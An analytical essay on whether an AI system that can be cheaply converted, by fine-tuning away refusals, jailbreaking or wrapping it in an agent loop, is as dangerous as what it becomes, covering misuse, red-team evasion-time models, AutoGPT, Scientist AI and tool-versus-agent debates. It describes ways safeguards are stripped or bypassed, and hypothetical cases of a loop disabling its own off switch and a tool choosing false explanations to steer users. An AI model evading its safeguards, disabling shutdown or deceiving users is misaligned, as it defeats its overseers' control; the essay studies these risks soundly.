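# Does cheap conversion between AI systems make their risks equal?

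## What the argument says and what it assumes

The argument from cheap conversion, a common one about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), holds that an AI system is as dangerous as whatever people could easily turn it into. Opponents of releasing a model for download use it when they point out that anyone can train the model's refusals away. Others apply it to chatbots whose safeguards a cleverly worded prompt can bypass, or to question-answering systems that a programmer could set to act on their own answers. The *starting system* is the AI system as its developer built or released it, and the *converted system* is what it becomes after the change. The *conversion cost* is the money, time, skill and data the change requires, plus the converter's risk of discovery.

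The argument is attractive because it is often roughly right. A safeguard that an amateur can remove in ten minutes gives little protection, and a safety assessment that leaves this out covers the wrong system. But when one system is easy to convert into another, their risks can be nearly equal or can differ by a factor of ten, and ease of conversion alone is not enough to determine which.

### Models, safeguards and ways around them

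A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called *weights*. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two nodes in the model's network, and training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A law firm might pay for it to get better contract drafts. *Scaffolding* is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps without changing its weights. With scaffolding, a model that could only answer questions can search the web, write a file, check the result and try again.

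A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train refusals into the model's weights. They also put safeguards around the model, such as monitoring of customers' accounts or a *classifier*, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines "universal" strictly, as a near-mechanical way of rewriting any question to get the same answer that a model with no restrictions would give.

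How well a safeguard can hold depends a good deal on who has the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an *open-weight model*. Users reach a *hosted model* only through the servers of its developer or a partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose developers publish weights, data and code without restrictions. At one of the levels in between, developers keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the hosted model, so users can alter some hosted models too.

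### The argument in steps

Let A be the starting system, and let B be a system that everyone agrees is dangerous. The argument then runs:

1. B is dangerous.
2. People can turn A into B.
3. The conversion is cheap.
4. So A is as dangerous as B.

An early version of the argument comes from the debate over whether developers should build AI as a tool or as an agent. A participant in the forum thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* remarked that replacing every "display the plan" with "execute the plan" turns a tool into an agent. A recent version is a rule for risk assessment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and a hosted model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring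 in place. The framework therefore applies the argument to open-weight models but not to hosted ones. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced it jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and has therefore endorsed the stricter rule for its own products.

The argument conflates two senses of "dangerous", hazard and risk. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. If people can cheaply turn A into B, then A shares B's potential for harm more or less by definition. But risk also depends on probability, and none of the three premises is about probability. The conclusion follows only if at least five more premises hold.

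### The premises it leaves out

The argument assumes that someone who means harm will carry out the conversion. People have done this with open-weight models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. But Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, which leaves highly motivated actors as the main concern. The argument also assumes that the person who means harm has the skill to do the conversion and can afford it. The novice Clymer and colleagues consider has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a conversion that a company would call trivial may be out of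 that person's reach.

This matters less if people share converted systems. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They argue that the interaction between tiers matters more than any tier alone, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. That seems right, but by their own account, fine-tuning and serving the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise. A user who downloads a stripped copy can skip the fine-tuning, but someone still has to serve the model.

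The converted system also has to match B's abilities. A cheap conversion may lose little ability if B is simply A without its safeguards, but it could fall well short if B is a different and stronger model. Even a successful jailbreak can produce an answer too vague to use, so Clymer and colleagues propose grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards.

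The argument also assumes that nobody will detect, stop or reverse the conversion. Open-weight and hosted models differ on this point. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that if a hosted model turns out to pose unacceptable risks, its provider can restrict or withdraw access. A user who holds the weights, by contrast, can run the model without any filter on its inputs and outputs. Clymer and colleagues describe safeguards that a hosted model's developer could use: identity checks at sign-up, classifiers on requests and answers, suspensions and then bans for suspicious accounts, reports to the authorities, cash rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and an update every 24 hours that trains the model and its classifiers against newly found jailbreaks. An attacker would have to evade all of these safeguards for as long as the project lasts.

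Two facts weaken the contrast between open-weight and hosted models. Websites that host open-weight models can take down dangerous copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to someone who has already saved the file. And hosting gives less protection where the provider sells fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the ability to fine-tune away a model's guardrails as the main argument for restricting open weights, and replies that researchers made the same attack work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model. Hosting therefore does not guarantee safety, but it can still make a difference, since a provider can screen the training data that customers upload or stop offering the service.

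The argument also assumes that B's abilities are not already available elsewhere. If they are, A and B may still be equally dangerous, but only because neither adds much to what people can do by other means. This added danger is called *marginal risk*, and developers can also use it as a test for release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models unequal access to substitutes with two kinds of adversary. Sophisticated ones can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or switch to a foreign model, and opportunistic ones mostly cannot. If an actor finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of still lacking one after *t* years is e^(−λt), and releasing a model adds only that fraction of its full usefulness to the actor's expected capability at that date. With Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, the fraction after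 one year is about 39%. For opportunists, with a rate near zero, it is close to 100%. Commey presents these rates as assumptions, but it is plausible that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster, which would mean the people best able to convert A tend to need it least.

The appeal to substitutes can also fail over time. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, each looks harmless by comparison, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one.

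Finally, the argument assumes that the risk comes from what people convert A into, not from what A does unconverted. This is usually true for the misuse of a well-guarded model, but it is false for harms that need no conversion, some of which are discussed below.

### A ratio in place of a yes or no

All but one of these premises are matters of degree, so it helps to ask how close A's risk comes to B's. Divide the people who might misuse B into groups. For each group, let *n* be the number of actors, *c* the share of them who convert A successfully before anyone stops them, *k* the share of B's harmful ability that the converted system retains, and *h* the expected harm per actor if that actor had B itself. Multiply the four for each group, add up the groups, and divide by the harm that would follow if everyone had B:

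R = Σ(n × c × k × h) ÷ Σ(n × h)

The argument from cheap conversion is right when R is close to 1, but when R is close to 0, A carries little of B's danger, however cheap the conversion. The conversion cost enters the formula only through *c*, which also depends on motive, skill, deterrence and detection.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 weak actors would each cause 1 unit of expected harm with B, and 10 strong actors would each cause 50. B's total is then 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 units.

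Suppose first that A is an open-weight model. A stripped copy is in circulation, 90% of the weak actors and all of the strong ones get a working version, and that version keeps 95% of the ability. The weak actors cause 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 1 = 855 units and the strong ones cause 10 × 1 × 0.95 × 50 = 475. The total is 1,330 units, so R is 0.89.

Now let A be a hosted model. 2% of the weak actors and 40% of the strong ones get past its safeguards, and the system they get keeps half of the ability. The weak actors cause 10 units of harm and the strong ones 100, so R is 110 ÷ 1,500, or about 0.07. Both conversions might have cost the people who managed them the same few hundred dollars.

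| Invented case | Weak actors who convert | Strong actors who convert | Ability kept | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, stripped copy in circulation | 90% | 100% | 95% | 0.89 |
| Open weights, default safeguards deter most weak actors | 38% | 100% | 95% | 0.56 |
| Hosted model, safeguards working | 2% | 40% | 50% | 0.07 |
| Hosted model, universal jailbreak public and unpatched | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.93 |

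The second row uses a figure from Commey, whose baseline assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though any sophisticated user can remove them. This figure is also an assumption, and much of the deterrent effect would disappear if a copy without the safeguards circulated. Still, a removable safeguard can be worth having because it works on people who don't bother to remove it.

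The last row shows how much the hosted case depends on a quick response. If the universal jailbreak stays open for one month in twelve and the safeguards work for the other eleven, the average over the year is 0.145, about double the figure for a year without the jailbreak. If nobody ever fixes it, the hosted model is no safer than the open one. The rule that Tse and colleagues propose in effect rounds the open-weight ratio up to 1 and ignores conversions of the hosted model. That is tolerable with the numbers in the first and third rows, but with those in the last row it would be a serious mistake about the hosted model. Tse and colleagues concede part of this in the framework, where they mention that fine-tuning services can override a hosted model's guardrails.

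In the ordinary hosted case, four strong actors who get past the safeguards account for 100 of the 110 units that get through. Halving the weak actors' success rate would lower the ratio only from 0.073 to 0.070, whereas halving the strong actors' rate would lower it to 0.04. But if the strong actors already have something as good as B, they would cause their harm anyway, so it doesn't count toward the marginal risk of either release method. That leaves 855 of 1,000 units for the open-weight model and 10 of 1,000 for the hosted one, or ratios of 0.86 and 0.01. Substitutes can therefore widen the gap between the two release methods while reducing the amount of harm at stake.

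The model is crude because it treats harm as proportional to ability, which is doubtful for any project with a threshold. Half of a working method may be useless, or it may be nearly as useful as the whole if the other half is in a library. The model also treats the groups as independent, although one strong actor who publishes a conversion changes *c* for every weak one. It counts only harm and leaves out what defenders could do with A. It is still useful for identifying which number people disagree about.

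### Where the shares could come from

The closest published relative of this ratio is the "uplift model" of Clymer and colleagues, who come mostly from Redwood Research, a safety research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They want to know whether a hosted assistant's safeguards keep misuse by novices below a chosen threshold, and they compare three situations: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and the same assistant with them. In each, the yearly risk is the number of attempts, *a*, times the damage per success, *D*, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds:

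Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on the project, and *f(t)* describes how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend. An assistant raises *p(t)* because people get further in the same time. Safeguards lower it because attackers spend part of their time evading them. As an invented example, suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the chance of success that an assistant without safeguards would have given in 20. Anyone who would have given up before day 60 does not reach that chance of success.

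The evasion times come from an experiment in which a red team, people hired to attack the system, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long each success takes. A banned tester would stop producing data, so the developer instead tells testers when a ban would have occurred and adds the time that a separate team needs to get a new account.

Subtracting the risk with no assistant from each of the other two figures, then dividing one result by the other, gives the counterpart of R for novices. This ratio is more useful than a bare jailbreak success rate because it accounts for attackers' patience. But Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose assumptions that overstate the risk. The false assumptions include that the number of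 attempts stays fixed, that attempts are independent, and that attackers send the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. The restriction to novices is a larger limitation here, because novices caused at most a tenth of the damage in the invented hosted example above.

They also simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak appears. With their example settings, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because large-scale harm takes novices weeks or months of work. A developer who has promised to react within one month would therefore have time to do so. They admit that the approach does not suit threats that someone could carry out in a few days. The premise that nobody stops the project in time is therefore hard to meet for slow projects but easy to meet for fast ones.

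### Chains of cheap steps

People often chain conversions together. One cheap fine-tuning run turns a small open-weight model into one that never refuses, another gives it more specialist knowledge, and a little software turns it into an agent. The chain continues until it reaches a frightening system. If each cheap step preserved the level of danger, the first system would be as dangerous as the last.

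"As dangerous as" is only approximately true at each step, and the errors compound. Suppose each step keeps 80% of the harmful ability that the argument claims for it. Rounding that up to "about the same" may seem harmless for one step, but after five steps only 33% remains (0.8⁵). Some actors also drop out along the way. If each step keeps a generous 95% of the ability and 90% of actors complete it, the combined figure after five steps is 46%. Each step also adds expense and another chance for someone to notice. Every step can therefore be sound and the conclusion still be wrong by a factor of two or three.

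The 33% is only an illustration. Some steps add ability, as scaffolding often does, and the losses from different steps may overlap. Once anyone has completed the chain and published the result, everyone else only has to download it. But the arithmetic still rules out inferring how dangerous the last system is from the low cost of each step. Someone has to build that system, or something close to it, and measure what it can do. Tse and colleagues ask developers of open-weight models to do this before release by simulating the tampering and testing the tampered model.

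### Textbooks and rented computers

The bare argument also proves too much, because it implies that a low conversion cost makes almost any useful object as dangerous as the worst thing people can make with it. A microbiology textbook is cheap, and a trained person with a laboratory could turn it into a dangerous project. A rented computer becomes a dangerous AI system for the price of a few hours' use, if someone has already published the weights to run on it.

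In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) use this point to argue against looking for safety inside models at all. They write that building a model nobody can misuse is like building "a computer that can't be used for bad things". Their best example is phishing. A phishing email can read like an ordinary email about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. This misuse involves no conversion between systems, so it doesn't matter how easy conversion is. They would put the defences where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

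They make a similar argument about biological weapons, saying that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. This argument has become less convincing than the rest of their case. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Unlike a textbook, a model can answer follow-up questions about a failed culture.

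A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of their points but rejects the general claim, on the ground that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place of use. The reply is the better guide to the argument from cheap conversion, which needs a way to treat textbooks and models differently without exempting either on principle. The ratio *c* provides part of that distinction. It is tiny for a textbook, because hardly anyone who owns the book can do the rest. It may be high for a rented computer, but an attacker who loses access to one rental company can use another, whereas an attacker without the weights has nothing to run on the computer if no comparable model exists. So one also has to ask how much of B's danger comes from A and how much comes from the other things the converter brings.

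### Why misuse and misalignment need separate answers

*Misuse* is harm that a person directs a system to cause, and *misalignment* is harm that a system causes by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks, separates the two by who the adversary is. In misuse the adversary is the user, and the defence is to keep dangerous capabilities away from people with bad intentions through security for the weights, restricted access and monitoring. In misalignment the adversary is the AI. The defence is better oversight during training and, in case that fails, treating the system as an untrusted insider whose permissions and actions need watching.

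The ratio above covers only misuse. It counts ill-intentioned people, and the hosted model scores well because its provider can shut them out. The count is different for misalignment, because the relevant conversions are often ones that well-meaning people make openly, such as giving a model tools or fine-tuning it for a new job. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends harm. Monitoring for suspicious customers will not catch such cases.

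A misaligned system can also do harm before anyone converts it. In the invented example of the hosted model, the ratio was 0.07. If both A and B, left as they are, would also cause 300 units of harm through misalignment, the comparison becomes 410 units against 1,800 and the ratio rises to 0.23, although no safeguard against misuse has changed. Larger misalignment harms, if equal for both systems, would make their risks nearly equal even without conversion. Open-weight release is important for misuse but may matter much less for misalignment. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks their framework identifies, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

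Easy conversion also doesn't show which way a system's aims will change. If a small amount of training can turn a well-behaved system A into a system B with bad aims, and a similar amount can turn B back into A, then the argument alone implies that B is as safe as A just as much as it implies that A is as dangerous as B.

Lowering one of the two risks can raise the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes how techniques that make an AI controllable, so that it follows instructions and accepts correction, can also make it easier to misuse. It also suggests that giving a system less agency lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse, since a system with few aims of its own has little reason to resist a bad instruction. On that view, converting a tool into an agent might increase the risk from misalignment and reduce the risk from misuse, so the claim that the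 tool is "as dangerous as" the agent can't be judged true or false until the speaker says which risk is meant.

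## Turning a question-answering AI into an agent

A *tool AI* answers questions or recommends plans and leaves people to act on them, while an *agent AI* carries out its plans itself. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied how to give a very capable AI safe goals. He thought the institute had overlooked the option of building a tool. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute, thought people could turn such a tool into an agent so easily that the difference would not matter much. Their emails over the next six weeks (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) contain an early and unusually clear version of the argument from cheap conversion.

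### The main loop

Karnofsky sketched a two-line program that predicts what would happen if somebody took a given action, then prints the prediction. He wrote that the program would seem to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across intellectual tasks, if its prediction function were as good as a person's and ran on better hardware with more data. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car.

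Tallinn worried that someone could connect a trivial "master" program to the predictor, on purpose or through a bug. His example was a program that keeps asking the predictor which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends that data. On 25 May he asked whether Karnofsky agreed that it was "rather trivial" to make the tool into an agent by adding a main loop that uses the predictor to maximise an explicit goal. Karnofsky answered the next day, "Probably though not definitely."

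His reservation was that a loop that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person could, although he thought the arguments that it would find a way were probably correct. He hardly disputed how much effort conversion would take, but he doubted that anyone would want to do it. He had written earlier that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He thought even a greedy owner of a tool AGI would ask it how to take over the world and then follow the instructions, and would want least of all to let it modify itself and act on its own.

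Karnofsky called the tool "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. Its misuse risk is close to the agent's even before anyone adds a loop, since a malicious user can carry out the plan by hand. If the tool is safer than the agent, that is mostly because it poses less risk of misalignment.

Tallinn replied that the motive would be competition, because groups with rival systems would feel strong pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person. In Karnofsky's picture, the first AGI is a tool, it has no harmful side effects, and nobody uses it to create another kind of AGI. By late June, Tallinn put the chance of this at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky thought the remaining disagreement was more about philosophy and how people would use such a system than about programming.

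### Display or execute

A year later, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) defined the two kinds of system in ways that differ by a single step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action would maximise parameter P, given data D | Display the action, its likely effects and the other high-scoring options |
| Agent | Calculate which action would maximise parameter P, given data D | Execute the action |

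He argued that programmers can separate the two steps in most or all modern software, so they can choose which version of step 2 to write. He meant this as reassurance, because it implies that almost any would-be agent could run as a tool instead. But the same separation also lets anyone with access to the code turn a tool into an agent. If the definitions are right, that conversion takes only the work of rewriting step 2.

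Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the institute's response on this point, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). His main technical objection was that the tool is already more dangerous than it sounds, though Tallinn's main loop would have been a natural argument for him to use. Displaying a plan is harder than the word "displaying" suggests. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a search tree with billions of branches. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as promised. So the program has to choose what to tell them, and its designers have to specify what makes one explanation better than another. A program that scores explanations by their outcomes might select a false one because it leads the user to act in a way that produces a high-scoring outcome.

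This seems to be the strongest point in the reply, because it undermines the claim that the two definitions differ only in step 2. A program that picks its words for their effect on the reader is already acting on the world, with the reader doing the physical work. Whether a real tool would do this depends on how its developers built or trained it, which Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify. He had in mind a program like Google Maps, which displays the best-scoring route and has no goal that misleading the user would serve.

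*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes how a tool might even help with its own conversion. In its example, a user asks an AI for the best plan for reaching some goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and probably the most effective one, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a program told to do a finite task and stop would not create a successor that never stops. The reply was that a program can propose one plan and stop as instructed, even if that plan would make it an agent. That is correct, but a person has to carry out the plan, so the argument again depends on what people would agree to do.

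### Reasons to add the loop

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's view that software normally advises people and waits. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval. He argued that people notice the software that consults them, but most code acts by itself because human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, takes this argument about why people would build agents furthest in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern holds that a world with only tools would be unstable because agents earn more and learn better.

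The point about earnings rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If a better AI prepares the same decision in one second, the person accounts for 60 of the 61 seconds, and a firm that removes the approval step can decide 61 times as fast. The incentive to convert a tool into an agent therefore grows as the tool improves, even if the conversion cost stays the same.

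People may also stop adding much to the quality of decisions. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which human players work with chess programs. The players once improved play by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

The more ambitious claim, about learning, is that a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, which experiment to run and when to consult an outside source. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so the option to act can't make it perform worse. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also covers only performance, not safety, and the option to act can harm bystanders even if it never lowers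 the system's score.

Whether people turn a question-answering AI into an agent depends more on their reasons for doing it than on how easy the conversion is. Many easy conversions never happen because nobody has a reason to do them, such as connecting a chess program to a grocery account. When the reward is large, people will fund a difficult conversion. Ease matters most for those with little to spend or little to gain, such as hobbyists and vandals. A company pursuing a billion-dollar market may make the same decision whether the conversion takes a weekend of programming or a year of research.

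Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. Karnofsky answered the claim that rival teams would race to build agents by saying that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety. He wrote that the appropriate response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His answer is reasonable, but it abandons the idea that tools would stay tools because nobody would be tempted to turn them into agents.

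### AutoGPT and the agents after it

In 2011 Karnofsky predicted that people would not connect such software to an agent that takes actions until they were very confident that it was safe. The first mass test of this prediction was AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

The user gave AutoGPT a name, a role and a few goals. The program asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command in a fixed format. It then ran the command, which might search the web, write a file or start another copy of the model, and added the result to the next request. This repeated until the model marked the task as finished or the user stopped it. By default the program asked for approval before each command, but users could turn that off with a setting, which in Karnofsky's terms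 changed "display" to "execute".

The loop took almost no work to write. BabyAGI, a similar program that the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published around the same time, had a little over a hundred lines of code in its first public version. GPT-4, by contrast, had cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People also had a motive to build agents, since huge numbers of users tried them within weeks. A popular first task was "make paperclips", a joke about a thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world to make them. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter.

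So the conversion was cheap, many people did it, and at least one of them gave the result a malicious goal, though perhaps not a serious one. But the converted system was much less capable than the agent people feared. AutoGPT often repeated steps, forgot what it had already done or wandered into irrelevant subtasks, while the user paid for every call to the model. Even a low error rate per step makes long tasks likely to fail. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task only 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 78% of the time. Running a model in a loop doesn't make each step more reliable, although better scaffolding can make up for some of the errors.

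Developers got much of the rest by training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI used it on web-browsing tasks to train the model behind Deep Research, an agent it released in February 2025 that searches the web and writes reports. Other developers similarly trained models to write and test code. This fits Gwern's prediction that systems would learn better by acting. Converting a model this way cost far more than AutoGPT did, and companies paid for it because a working agent was worth more to them than a chatbot.

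The history therefore only partly supports the argument from cheap conversion. In 2023 the cheap conversion produced a weak agent, and strong agents came later from an expensive one. Now that developers have trained models for agency, a hobbyist can put a simple loop around one of them and get an agent that works far better than AutoGPT did. The loop is no more expensive than before, but much of what people once had to add is already in the model's weights.

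*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, reached a similar verdict early on. One participant credited Karnofsky with something like foresight about generative AI, since the first widely useful general systems mostly answered questions, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning because people were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Both judgements look right, since Karnofsky correctly predicted the form in which general AI would first arrive but overestimated how long people would leave it in that form.

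### Scientist AI

If ordinary language models become agents so easily, one response is to build a predictor that has less agency from the start. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed this in 2025 under the name *Scientist AI* and founded a nonprofit to develop it. *Introducing LawZero*, his presentation of the nonprofit, describes a system without memory or aims that estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm, so that such actions can be rejected.

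In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (its preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They want to limit the first two and pursue the third. They accept that the cheap-conversion objection applies to ordinary language models. A model that only predicts human text has no goal as a predictor, they write, but scaffolding, training to follow instructions or reinforcement learning can easily give it one. This is partly because people pursue goals when they write, so a model that imitates them in a suitable context will often behave as if it had goals too.

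Their design changes the training in two ways. *Contextualisation* rewrites most of the training text as reports about who said what. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a true statement that Ptolemy wrote this, and the predictor has to work out separately whether the claim itself is true. Under *consequence invariance*, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone hears it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup accurately, and who can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Consequence invariance also responds to Yudkowsky's worry about explanations, since a predictor never rewarded in training for its effect on readers has no obvious reason to choose its answers for that effect.

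Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that such training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They group possible predictors by how well each fits the training target. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training could multiply that share. Then:

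chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

As an invented example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous (*R*) and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold (*C*), the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such answers. They haven't measured either quantity in a working system, so the bound depends on those arguments being right.

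Even a perfect predictor would be easy to put in a loop. A short program could list possible actions, query the predictor for the probability that each would achieve the user's goal, and execute the best one. This is nearly the same as Tallinn's main loop. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't rule out using the predictor in an agentic system, and they intend some such uses themselves. In their design, any agency is in scaffolding code that people can read and audit, and the predictor acts as a gate on what the scaffolding does. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, where the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and how uncertain they are, before the installation.

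The gate compares the odds of harm if the system answers or acts with the odds if it does nothing, and blocks the output if answering or acting would raise the odds too much. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that revealing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, a figure added here for illustration, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

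But the gate is part of the software around the predictor, so someone with a copy of the weights could leave it out. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse the system and say that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated. Bengio and colleagues exclude both misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor from their proof. Scientist AI is therefore in much the same position as other models on misuse, where the risk depends on who holds the weights, so the case for it has to rest on misalignment.

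Even Bengio, the leading advocate of non-agentic AI, wrote in 2025 that he aimed to explore how a trustworthy predictor could serve as a foundation for safe agents, and the 2026 design allows for them. This is consistent with his position, because he wants the agency to be explicit and checked. But it supports the view that almost everyone who has a good non-agentic AI will find some reason to let it act.

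### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would use law to separate tools from agents. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes that developers remain free to build powerful tools but not systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one or two of these properties could be acceptable under suitable safety rules. To support this restriction, he proposes limits on the computing power developers may use and strict liability for the most dangerous combinations.

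How well Aguirre's line survives the objection depends on which property a system lacks. A self-driving car may be autonomous and quite skilled at driving, but no loop will make it general. A program that predicts protein structures will still only predict protein structures when run in a loop. Narrow systems like these are hard to convert, so Aguirre's line looks solid for them.

The case for permitting a system is much weaker when it is general and intelligent and lacks only autonomy, because a loop supplies autonomy. AutoGPT's results suggested that a loop alone wasn't enough, which was a fair reply to this objection in 2023. A regulator could have let companies sell general chatbots while forbidding them to train models for long autonomous tasks, and amateurs with loops would have got poor results. That reply fails once a model has been trained for such tasks, even if its developer sells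 it as a chatbot. The proposal would therefore have to restrict how developers train general models as well as how people deploy them. Otherwise, it would permit a system that people could turn into a forbidden one by changing a single setting.

A rule against deploying agents would still have some effect, because large companies run most copies of the best models and are easy to sue. The limits on computing power also help, because they apply to the model itself, and scaffolding can't replace a training run that never took place. But those limits restrict very capable tools as well as agents, so developers have less freedom to build tools than it first appears.

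### Whose aims the loop serves

Whether easy conversion makes misalignment risks equal depends on the AI inside the loop. If it is an honest predictor of the kind Bengio describes, the goal is written in the loop, where the loop's author can read it, and deleting the loop turns the agent back into a tool. In Tallinn's example, the aim of removing the oxygen comes from whoever wrote the master program, or from a bug in it.

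Even so, such a system can do things that nobody asked for. Suppose a shop owner sets a loop to maximise sales, and the predictor truthfully reports that sales will be slightly higher if nobody can switch the system off. A loop that always executes the highest-scoring action will then disable the switch. Nothing in the predictor favours survival, but the whole system behaves as if it did, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The system has no ultimate aim of its own here, but it pursues the owner's aim by a means the owner would have rejected. A gate could block the action if its designers had thought to count disabling the switch as a harm. The loop may also store notes between steps, which gives the system the memory that the designers left out of the predictor.

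An ordinary language model contributes more to how the resulting agent behaves. It has learned from human writing how to interpret requests sensibly, which is probably why early agents were more often incompetent than dangerously literal. A participant in the 2023 discussion remarked that getting such a system to follow a user's intent seemed roughly as hard as stating the intent in plain English. Another replied that a model could also learn deception from its training text and deceive without being told to. Both tendencies come from training, and scaffolding gives the model more opportunities to act on them.

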